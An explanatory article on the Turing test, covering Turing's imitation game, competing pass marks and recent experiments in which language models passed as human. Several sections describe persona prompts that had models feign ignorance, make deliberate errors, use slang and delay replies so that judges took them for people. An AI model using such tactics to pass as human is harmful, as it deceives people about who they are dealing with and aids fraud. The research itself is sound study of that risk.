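# The Turing test as a measure of whether language models can pass for humans, and its limits for guarding against misuse

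## Turing's imitation game and what counts as passing it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can converse in writing so much like a person that a questioner cannot reliably tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". No machine passed a controlled version for more than seventy years, until large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did so. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (May 2026) that people who questioned a human and a model given suitable instructions side by side did no better than chance at identifying the human.

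Results like this raise the worry that people have no defence against fraudsters, propagandists and fake survey respondents who use the same models. If people cannot tell a machine from a human when that is their only task, they presumably cannot do it in their inbox or on a dating site either. The first of several steps in this argument depends on what it means to pass the test, and researchers have used at least three pass marks.

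### The game Turing described

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought the question led to arguments over what "machine" and "think" mean, and that it would be absurd to settle these with something like an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and a judge, whom Turing called the "interrogator", sits in another. The judge knows the pair only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

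The players give all their answers as text, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't help the judge identify them. When a machine joins the game, the text-only channel also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The hidden players, whom he called witnesses, may boast about their strength or charm as much as they like, but the judge cannot ask for a demonstration.

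A machine then takes the part of the man, who was pretending to be a woman. Turing replaces the question "can machines think?" with whether the judge will now go wrong as often as before. This criterion contains no fixed percentage. If judges mistake the man for the woman in four games out of ten, a machine that also wins four out of ten has done as well as he did. Because the machine is compared with a human who is also pretending, somebody has to run the man-woman game first to find out how often the man wins.

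The version that became standard drops this stage and has a human and a machine both try to convince the judge that they are human. Turing's wording allows for this, since he restates the game a few pages later with a computer in the first role and a man in the second. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, point out that the machine has to deceive in the standard version, while the human only has to be honest. They read Turing's original description as avoiding this imbalance, because a man and a machine both pretend to be women and so both have to lie. However, a judge who believes the question is "man or woman?" may miss a machine because they aren't looking for one. The standard version is therefore better for finding out whether people can recognise machines.

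In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he argues that a machine built for the game would get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. So even in Turing's original version, doing well at the game partly meant hiding ability.

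### A forecast that became a pass mark

The paper's best-known number comes from a separate prediction Turing made before answering his critics. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of around 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore fool the judge at least 30% of the time.

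Turing's 30% figure comes from a forecast about technology around the year 2000. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, explicitly separate this forecast from the criterion for passing the test. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. It still became a target, probably because it was the only number available.

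The most famous claim that a machine had passed the Turing test came from the organisers of a 2014 University of Reading event in London, where 33% of the judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which helped explain away its odd English and patchy general knowledge. But about two-thirds of the judges were not fooled, which means that judges could tell the machine from a person, though imperfectly. A criterion that counts this result as a pass is therefore too weak if the point is to learn whether people can recognise a machine.

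The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1990 to 2020, set a stricter standard. Its entrants tried to fool a panel of expert judges. The organisers gave out smaller prizes each year but never awarded the grand prize, reserved for a system that passed robustly. Neither the prize nor the London event was a controlled experiment like those researchers have run since 2023.

### Language models, prompts and personas

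Goostman's programmers gave it a character to play, and people who enter a language model in the test do something similar by other means. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, an account of the 2026 experiments, describes a language model as a program that has learned the statistical patterns of human writing well enough to predict the next word in a sequence. The program writes a whole reply by repeating that prediction. Developers train the model further on feedback, which tends to make it helpful, wordy and careful about controversial opinions, unlike most strangers in a chat room.

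A prompt is text that gives a model instructions before it answers. The plain prompt in the 2026 experiments stated that the model was entering a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and some news too recent to be in the model's training data. A persona prompt adds a human character and writing style for the model to adopt. Jones and Bergen used an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang.

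Their best prompt from 2023 describes a character who is young and "kind of sassy", types mostly in lowercase, rarely uses a full sentence where a word or two will do, knows little and is "pretty bad at math". It also warns against overdoing the slang and spelling mistakes, especially at the start, because a forced persona is suspicious. The bad maths repeats Turing's wrong sum, and the ignorance repeats Goostman's excuse. The software also delayed each reply by one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount, since a paragraph that appeared instantly would reveal that a machine wrote it.

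The test therefore evaluates a model together with its prompt. In the 2023 games, Jones and Bergen found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on its instructions (the 6% comes from only 18 games). They argue that a model can pass even if it needs a prompt, because every program runs on instructions somebody wrote, and a model with no prompt would fail simply by admitting to being an AI. This is a good argument where deception is concerned, since a fraudster can write a prompt too. Whether needing a prompt counts against the model's intelligence is a separate question.

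### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and then says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing mentions a similar game without the second witness, the *viva voce*, which examiners often use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. Researchers like the two-party format because they don't need a second human online for every game. It also removes a source of noise, since the machine cannot win merely by being compared with an unusually dull human.

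In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and a machine at once and has to pick the human. This is usually harder for the machine than a test with one witness, because the judge can ask both the same question and compare their answers. A judge with only one witness has to rely on their own idea of how people write, which may be inaccurate.

The three-party format also fixes the share of machines at half. A judge who meets a single stranger has to guess how common machines are in the game, and that guess affects the verdict. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen randomly split their judges into four groups, three of which faced a program, so a judge who called every witness a machine would have been right most of the time. The problem was worse in the public game of 2023. Too few humans were online at some hours, so players met one machine after another, and many came to assume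 that the next stranger would be a machine. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 of 6,845 games for this reason. In the three-party format, general suspicion neither helps nor hurts, because the judge has to choose between two witnesses, one of whom is always human.

There is some evidence that the difference between the three-party and two-party formats matters. Jones and Bergen report that judges caught the machine more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests with older language models, while in the two-party test of 2024 GPT-4 passed for human in about half its games. But those experiments also differed in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the format alone.

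### Chance, or the human rate

The usual alternative to a 30% pass mark is 50%, the score that guessing would give. A stricter proposal is that judges should call the machine human as often as they call real humans human. In a two-party test, a machine can meet the first standard and fail the second, as GPT-4 did in 2024. Judges called it human in 54% of games, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but they called real humans human in 67%, a significantly higher rate.

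The second verdict is more informative, because in a two-party test 50% is not the point at which judges stop being able to tell machines from humans. Judges who say "human" to 67% of the humans and 54% of the machines are detecting some difference, even if not much. If judges recognised every human but also called half of the machines human, a machine would score exactly 50%, yet every "machine" verdict would be correct. If judges instead called only 30% of witnesses human, whoever the witness was, a machine would score 30% even though the judges could not tell it from a person.

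Using the human rate as the standard has its own problems. Some object that it is unfair because the machine has to lie and the human does not. The rate also changes. Jones and Bergen found that real people passed as human only 66% of the time in 2023. They expected this figure to shift with opinion, because humans are easy to recognise while machines are poor, but judges start to suspect everybody as machines improve. A machine could then meet the standard partly because judges had become less willing to believe that real people were human.

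The three-party test removes most of this problem because each game has exactly one winner. If the machine's win rate (the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human) is *w*, the human's is 1 − *w*, and the two are equal only when *w* is 50%. Matching chance is therefore the same standard as matching the humans. Jones and Bergen conclude that a good score in a two-party test shows that a machine is easily mistaken for a human, whereas 50% in a three-party test shows that it is indistinguishable from one. That conclusion applies only to the judges and conversation length tested, and might not hold for an expert given an hour.

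### Why a pass needs a machine that fails

A machine can also reach a 50% win rate without imitating people well. If judges are bored and click at random, any machine will get about that score. A small experiment can also miss a real difference between the machine and a person. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game in which a language model imitated one of the researchers, and people who knew that researcher had to pick the real one. They picked correctly in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). With so few rounds, this does not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.26), but that is not enough to show that the model passed. The researchers sensibly treat the result as no more than suggestive.

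To check that judges are paying attention, researchers include ELIZA in the same experiment, as a machine that attentive judges ought to catch. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that key words in the user's input trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and the program assembles its reply from the pieces. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) gives an example. When the input contains "you are" followed by other words, the program answers "What makes you think I am" and adds those words. If a user types "You are entitled to your opinion", ELIZA replies "What makes you think I am entitled to my opinion?" It changes "your" to "my" and repeats the rest of the words after "you are". In its best-known script, ELIZA plays a psychotherapist, a role in which answering everything with a question seems appropriate.

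According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not as a way to fool anyone, and he objected when others treated it as a candidate for Turing's test. Users were still so taken with the program that they wanted privacy while they confided in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Researchers now call the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities the ELIZA effect.

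The loosest criterion, that a machine passes if it convinces some people, is too weak because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, still meets it. Judges took ELIZA for a human in 22% of games in both 2023 and 2024, and in 2023 it did better than every version of GPT-3.5, a far more capable model. Among the online workers in the 2026 study, it won 20 of 73 games, two wins short of passing the 30% mark. This is partly because judges now have firm ideas about how an AI behaves, and ELIZA does not fit them. Some judged it human because they thought no AI would be so rude, and some in the earlier study thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

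ELIZA works well as a check on the experiment. In 2024, the true rate at which judges took it for human was between 15% and 31%, with 95% credibility, far below 50%. The judges were evidently paying attention, and the test could reveal a difference between human and machine. Without such a check, a score near 50% for another machine would mean little. A machine passes, in a sense strict enough to be useful, when judges do no better than chance at identifying the human in a test that has been shown to reveal a difference where one exists.

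Even so, a pass limits how large the judges' advantage could be but doesn't prove that they have none. The corresponding range for GPT-4 in 2024 was 44% to 63%, so judges may have been catching it as often as 56% of the time. Jones and Bergen therefore also tested a stronger claim, that the machine wins significantly more than half its games. They know of nobody who had proposed this as a condition for passing, but it is useful because random clicking cannot produce it. GPT-4.5 met this condition with the persona prompt.

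### From passing to protection

A result of this kind shows whether a model can pass in a few minutes of chat with a judge who knows that one of two witnesses is a machine and whose only task is to identify it. Whether people can spot AI content is a wider question that covers emails, product reviews, photographs and voices on the telephone. People encounter these without warning, without a human to compare with the machine, and without knowing how much of what they see comes from machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that laboratory results probably set a lower bound on deception outside the laboratory, because people are less alert in ordinary life. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the test, and checking it requires a different kind of evidence.

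Whether spotting an imitation protects anyone is even further from what Turing's test measures. A person can recognise a cloned voice only after the money is gone, while someone else can believe the whole call and lose nothing because the bank stopped the payment.

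## How language models have done in the test

The main evidence that language models can pass comes from three experiments that Jones and Bergen published together in May 2026. Two used five-minute games and one used fifteen-minute games. Other researchers have tried different languages, formats and models, and their results vary.

### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen first recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego. After analysing those games, they repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw the two chats side by side and sent the first message in each. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters in a message. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready,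 judges picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median conversation contained eight messages, so a typical judge decided after reading about four replies from each witness.

In two of their four rounds, judges met OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both with the persona prompt. In the other two, they met one of the same models with the plain prompt, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that also had the plain prompt. The researchers chose the two main models and the persona because they did best together in a pilot of seven models and five prompts. The results therefore describe some of the best imitators available at the time, not a typical chatbot. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not change the pass mark afterwards.

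They analysed 1,023 games, in which the machines had these win rates:

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges compared each model with a real person and chose which one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt in 185 of its 254 games, almost three quarters. They chose LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games overall, but the results differed between the two groups of judges. Students chose it slightly less often than the real person, by a margin that could be due to chance, while online workers chose it significantly more often.

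GPT-4.5's win rate was half as high with the plain prompt as with the persona prompt, and neither it nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA with the plain prompt. In UC San Diego's account of the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. GPT-4o never received the persona prompt in these games, so its 21% win rate doesn't show that it is a poor imitator. In an earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

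Students did better than online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. Even so, students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 74 of 107 games.

### Why a 73% win rate is not indistinguishability

If a machine wrote exactly as people do, judges choosing between the two windows would be right half the time in the long run, however they chose. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) therefore puts a machine's best possible score at 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above that, winning 185 of 254 games (73%). The 95% interval, which is roughly the range of long-run win rates that fit this result, runs from about 67% to 78%, so 50% is far outside it.

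So the judges were responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses rather than guessing, but they usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human in 73% of games.

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine which scores differently from humans has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that if two real people competed as witnesses, one might also win most of the time because of their personality or writing style. A machine that beats the average person may therefore resemble an unusually convincing person. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been asked to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

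This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 passes for human, but weaker evidence that nothing distinguishes it from the humans it played against, because the model played the same character in all 254 games. A judge who learned to recognise that character could do much better than chance, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since turned 557 of the paired conversations into a test for software judges. The human judges in the experiment had no way to learn to recognise the character, because nobody told them after each round whether they were right. Outside the laboratory, whoever runs the model can also change the character once people start to recognise it.

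Judges who faced GPT-4.5 picked the human only 27% of the time, while guessing would have given them an even chance. A person trying to avoid deception would therefore do better to guess than to judge as they did.

### Games three times as long

Four replies from each witness gave judges little evidence. Among the five-minute games, judges were more accurate against LLaMa-3.1 in those that ran longer, which suggested that more time would help. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. Judges could not end a game early, and the median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

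Both language models passed again. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of its 151, while ELIZA won only 17% of its 95. But GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant (p = 0.05 after a statistical correction), so the evidence that it does better than people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers to GPT-5's 59% does not show that the extra ten minutes helped the judges, because the model and the participants changed too. The persona prompt may also have suited GPT-5 less well, since the researchers had chosen it for how it worked with other models. LLaMa-3.1 is the only language model that played at both lengths. Its win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, which is small enough to be chance. Longer games may help judges somewhat, but even with fifteen minutes they did not identify the human more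 often than chance.

### A test in Finnish

All of these judges were in the United States and chatted in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because much less Finnish text exists and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier experiments, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns.

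In May 2026, 36 people completed a three-party game against ChatGPT 5.2. The judge typed a question to both another participant and the model, and the two answers appeared on the screen at the same time, so judges could not use reply speed to tell them apart. Judges had to ask at least three questions and asked about five on average. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

The researchers had ChatGPT 5.2 write the persona. They described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model answer credibly. The resulting prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, and sometimes dodges a question. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model by an unknown amount. ChatGPT 5.2 could therefore work out much of what it takes to seem human, an ability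 Bergen had found lacking in earlier models, but the researchers still had to ask it to do so.

In their final verdicts, judges were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three were too unsure to count either way. The researchers had expected judges to beat chance. They had also decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and by that rule it passed.

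### How a weak experiment passes a machine

GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 both count as having passed, but on very different evidence. Finnish judges of ChatGPT 5.2 were right in 47% of their verdicts. With only 36 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 63%, so the experiment cannot show whether judges are as badly misled as they were by GPT-4.5 or can find the human nearly two times in three, which would be a useful skill.

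The difficulty is that a machine passes when researchers fail to find a difference between it and a human, which is more likely when they run fewer games. In an experiment with 36 verdicts, judges need to be right about 24 times for the result to count as better than chance. If they could really pick out the human 60% of the time, they would still fall short of 24 in roughly three experiments out of four, and the machine would pass each time.

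One of the results from the United States has the same problem. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of 76 games (42%) among online workers. That is not significantly below 50%, so on that group alone it passed. If it had won 42% of 254 games, the rate would have been significantly below 50% and it would have failed, as it clearly did among the students.

The ELIZA check deals with part of this problem. Jones and Bergen's judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games and 83% of the fifteen-minute games. The Finnish experiment had no such check, but its judges' verdicts based on writing style were wrong significantly more often than right, which is some indirect evidence that the judges were not clicking at random.

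Including ELIZA in the test does not make up for a small sample, though. If judges can identify ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, they can notice a large difference between a machine and a person. But they might notice a smaller difference in a newer model too rarely for an experiment with few games to detect. Researchers would need about 385 games against the same machine to show that judges' accuracy is within five percentage points of 50%.

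GPT-4.5's result with the persona prompt avoids the difficulty because it is significantly above 50%. The Finnish result is best taken as evidence that testing in Finnish did not give judges the large advantage the researchers had predicted.

### A model that failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got nearly the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. Judges in their three-party test identified the machine in 97% of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's man-woman game as a baseline, and the result was fairly even, at 43%. The machine therefore did far worse than the people pretending in that game.

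This experiment had almost the same number of games as the Finnish one, but here the number was sufficient, since even the low end of the 95% interval puts the judges' accuracy at about 86%. A few dozen games are enough to show that a machine is easy to catch, but it takes hundreds to show that one is almost impossible to catch.

Several things could explain why GPT-4-Turbo failed where later models passed. It was an older model, its prompt asked for formal language, nearly the opposite of a persona that writes in slang, and the judges had no time limit. The lack of a time limit probably matters least, because the Finnish judges had none either and did no better than chance. The prompt seems to matter more, since GPT-4.5 did much worse without its persona. But the experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they cannot show how much each one contributed.

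A model's failure in the Turing test is less informative about the risk of misuse than a pass. It shows that one model with one set of instructions was easy to catch, but a fraudster can try other models and instructions until one combination works.

### Two-minute chats with strangers

The largest Turing-style experiment is also one of the earliest with modern language models. In the spring of 2023, the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched an online game in which people chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, and in most chats each side sent four or five messages.

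The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and the company's Jurassic-2. Each had a name, a job and a personality, and some also had the local weather and news in their prompts in case a player asked. They paused as if typing, and some left the chat when a player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games. They correctly identified 60% of the bots (their hit rate) and mistook 27% of the humans for bots (their false alarm rate). With millions of guesses, the 33-point gap between these rates cannot be due to luck. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% figure as not much higher than chance, which understates how well players did because it leaves out their verdicts on humans.

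People could therefore tell these bots from humans reasonably well after two minutes in 2023. The figure is flawed, because many players pretended to be bots, which would have made the humans harder to recognise, and anyone could play as often as they liked. Some of the bots were there for entertainment, including one that played Moses, so the average across all of them probably understates what the most convincing ones could do. The models behind them are also now more than three years old.

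### Imitating a particular person

In all these games, the machine only had to pass for a human. Some frauds depend on impersonating someone the victim knows. Wellyanto and colleagues tested something closer to this in the Personal Imitation Game, published in November 2026. The judges were friends who had known the imitated researcher for an average of six and a half years.

The system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without any extra training. Its prompt contained the results of a personality questionnaire, notes on the researcher's writing style, and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software searched an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt. Players had up to ten minutes to discuss an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper.

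The machine won seven of its 20 games against the real man. It also played ten games against a friend who was trying to imitate him, and judges chose the machine in seven of those. This suggests that the machine might be more convincing than a friend but less convincing than the man himself. However, with only ten games, the 95% confidence interval for its 70% win rate runs from 40% to 89%, so the win over the friends is no more certain than the loss to the real man. The real man also had to play two games at once, which may have made him less like himself.

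In the games without a machine, Wellyanto and colleagues had ten groups of three friends imitate one another, and paid judges $5 for a correct answer. The judges found the right friend in only 17 of 30 games. That is too few games for a firm conclusion, but people may be poor at recognising their friends from a short typed conversation about an elephant. If so, a machine's skill at imitation is only part of the reason it fools them.

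The friends who played against the machine did not know that an AI might be involved, unlike the judges in a normal Turing test. When the researchers asked them afterwards, before revealing the truth, 14 of the 20 said they had not suspected an AI.

### Newer models and harder tests

All of these models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest to have faced human judges in live conversation in the studies covered here. Research with more recent models has mostly used other kinds of tests. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate one another instead of people. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people judged answers GPT-5 had already written and could not question it.

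Other experiments have tested models in group discussions and in speech. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into groups in which everyone was both judge and witness. People sometimes mistook the models for humans, but 17 people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Speech may still be harder to imitate than text, since judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) gave the right answer about 73% of the time for spoken dialogues.

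A newer model will not necessarily score higher with the same prompt. GPT-5 did not match GPT-4.5's win rate, and a model that has become better at mathematics or programming may be no better at imitating how a bored teenager chats. This matters less for the risk of misuse, because anyone can download LLaMa-3.1, which has already passed the test and will remain available to deceivers even if later models score lower.

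There is a larger gap in the evidence about judges. Jones and Bergen list several experiments that still need to be done, including games with judges who are experts in AI or psychology, who are rewarded for correct answers, or who practice with feedback. In their own data, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges. That makes it less likely that ordinary familiarity helps, but it does not rule out specialists doing much better. The effect of rewarding correct answers has not been properly tested either. In the Personal Imitation Game, the friends who faced the machine were paid $10 a round whether they were right or wrong.

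The tests also haven't included games of several hours. Some Finnish games lasted more than an hour, but they had about five questions each and so contained less conversation than the fifteen-minute games in the United States. Jones and Bergen expect longer tests to give a better idea of how models would do in social engineering, where a deceiver builds up trust over time to get money or information. A romance fraud can go on for weeks, which gives a model many more chances to contradict itself but also gives the victim more reasons to overlook the contradictions.

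## What passing shows about intelligence and humanlikeness

Turing designed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it is a good replacement. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an early version of their report on the five-minute games, cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments. Much of the dispute concerns an argument that runs roughly as follows:

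1. Judges who may ask whatever they like cannot tell the machine from a person.
2. If the machine were less intelligent than the person, the judges would notice.
3. The intelligence in the replies belongs to the machine, and not to the people who built or instructed it.
4. Anything that can reply as intelligently as a person, without borrowing somebody else's intelligence, is itself intelligent.

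If all four premises are true, a machine that passes is intelligent. "Intelligent" here has the meaning the philosopher Ned Block gives it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is having thought or reason at all, as even a dull person does.

The experiments with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are good evidence that ordinary judges cannot tell the machine from a person in a short chat, but they are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument.

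### Would judges notice a lack of intelligence?

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that the test relies on fallible human judges. Because of the ELIZA effect, a judge may find nothing wrong with a machine that has no intelligence. Block makes the same point and thinks it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

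Turing defended the test by arguing that a judge can keep asking questions. In one of his imagined exchanges, the witness has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that even a sceptic would hesitate to call a machine a simple trick if it could keep answering like this.

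This answer is reasonable if judges ask such questions. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A friendly judge treats the witness like any other stranger, while a probing one looks for the abilities that experts associate with intelligence. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges were closer to the friendly kind. They tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%.

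Asking more questions about knowledge might not have worked as Turing imagined. Judges took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and those who gave it as their reason were among the most accurate, so a machine that showed too much knowledge could be easier to identify.

The prompts were written with this in mind. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt told the model that it did "not have expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. Segersven and Henttonen report that the prompt in the Finnish test told ChatGPT 5.2 to aim at being a credible ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one, and to avoid balanced analysis and understanding everything too quickly.

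GPT-4.5 provides the clearest evidence that the score doesn't measure intelligence. The persona prompt doubled its win rate but can hardly have made the model more intelligent, since it called for very short answers and limited knowledge.

These games do little to show that judges would notice a lack of intelligence, because judges mostly weren't looking for intelligence, and a machine that displayed a lot of it would have been easier to catch. This doesn't mean the models are unintelligent, since a witness who plays dumb could have any level of intelligence. In half of the games, judges also probed what might be called social intelligence by asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see this as the hardest part of being human for a machine to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic.

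### Who deserves the credit for the replies?

Block argues that passing would not prove intelligence even if judges never made mistakes. He imagines a machine that takes all its answers from a stored list of conversations. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps each one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth. Block says this machine would always reply sensibly but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

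Block's machine gives only replies that its programmers recorded, so if it makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the man is brilliant.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is challenging the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, but his machine is only impractical.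 *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Block's argument works against the definition, but passing could still be evidence of intelligence in machines that people can actually build, partly because a complete table of replies would be far too large. A judge sends each witness about four messages in a five-minute game. Block's figure of 10¹⁵ possibilities for each message gives (10¹⁵)⁴, or 10⁶⁰, sequences, and the table would need a reply for every one. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of about 4 × 10¹¹ stored numbers, so it cannot be such a table. Real judges are much more predictable than this calculation assumes, though, especially when they make small talk. Block suggests that a small store of replies combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, and the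 calculation doesn't rule out such a mixture.

In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says he thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people have their own even though their parents helped to produce it. Language models do learn, but from an enormous amount of human writing, so a sceptic can say that they mostly echo the people who wrote it. Testing them on new problems gives better evidence on this than making small talk with them.

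### Does the persona prompt do the work?

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed reliably only with a persona, but Jones and Bergen call crediting the researchers who wrote it, rather than the models, "a distinction without a difference". They point out that ELIZA's wins also depended on a programmer, and that a developer could train a model to behave like the persona without a prompt. They add that models are arguably so flexible because prompts change their behaviour so easily.

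Block's way of assigning credit is more useful for judging intelligence than the comparison with ELIZA, because hardly anybody thinks ELIZA's wins show that it is intelligent. Block's programmers wrote every reply in advance. Jones and Bergen only described a character, and GPT-4.5 had to produce the answers that character might give to questions the researchers had never seen. The model therefore deserves the credit for the replies, and Jones and Bergen deserve it for the choice of character.

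Choosing a persona takes some understanding of what judges expect from a human. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt partly to reduce the researchers' influence on this choice. Other teams can also repeat the procedure in another language or community without inventing a new persona, which should make their results easier to compare.

The persona may also win through superficial tricks, such as slang and missing full stops, that people don't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen agree that judges paid a lot of attention to style, but argue that such tricks alone cannot be enough, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. This argument is not convincing, because a machine can beat a real person on style if the judge goes by style. Judges in Finland often took a machine's colloquial answers for human ones. Giving the same persona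 to a much weaker model would better show how much the persona contributes.

### Can a machine converse without understanding?

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a machine can pass the test without understanding language. He knows no Chinese, and imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to find which symbols to send back. With a good enough rulebook, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

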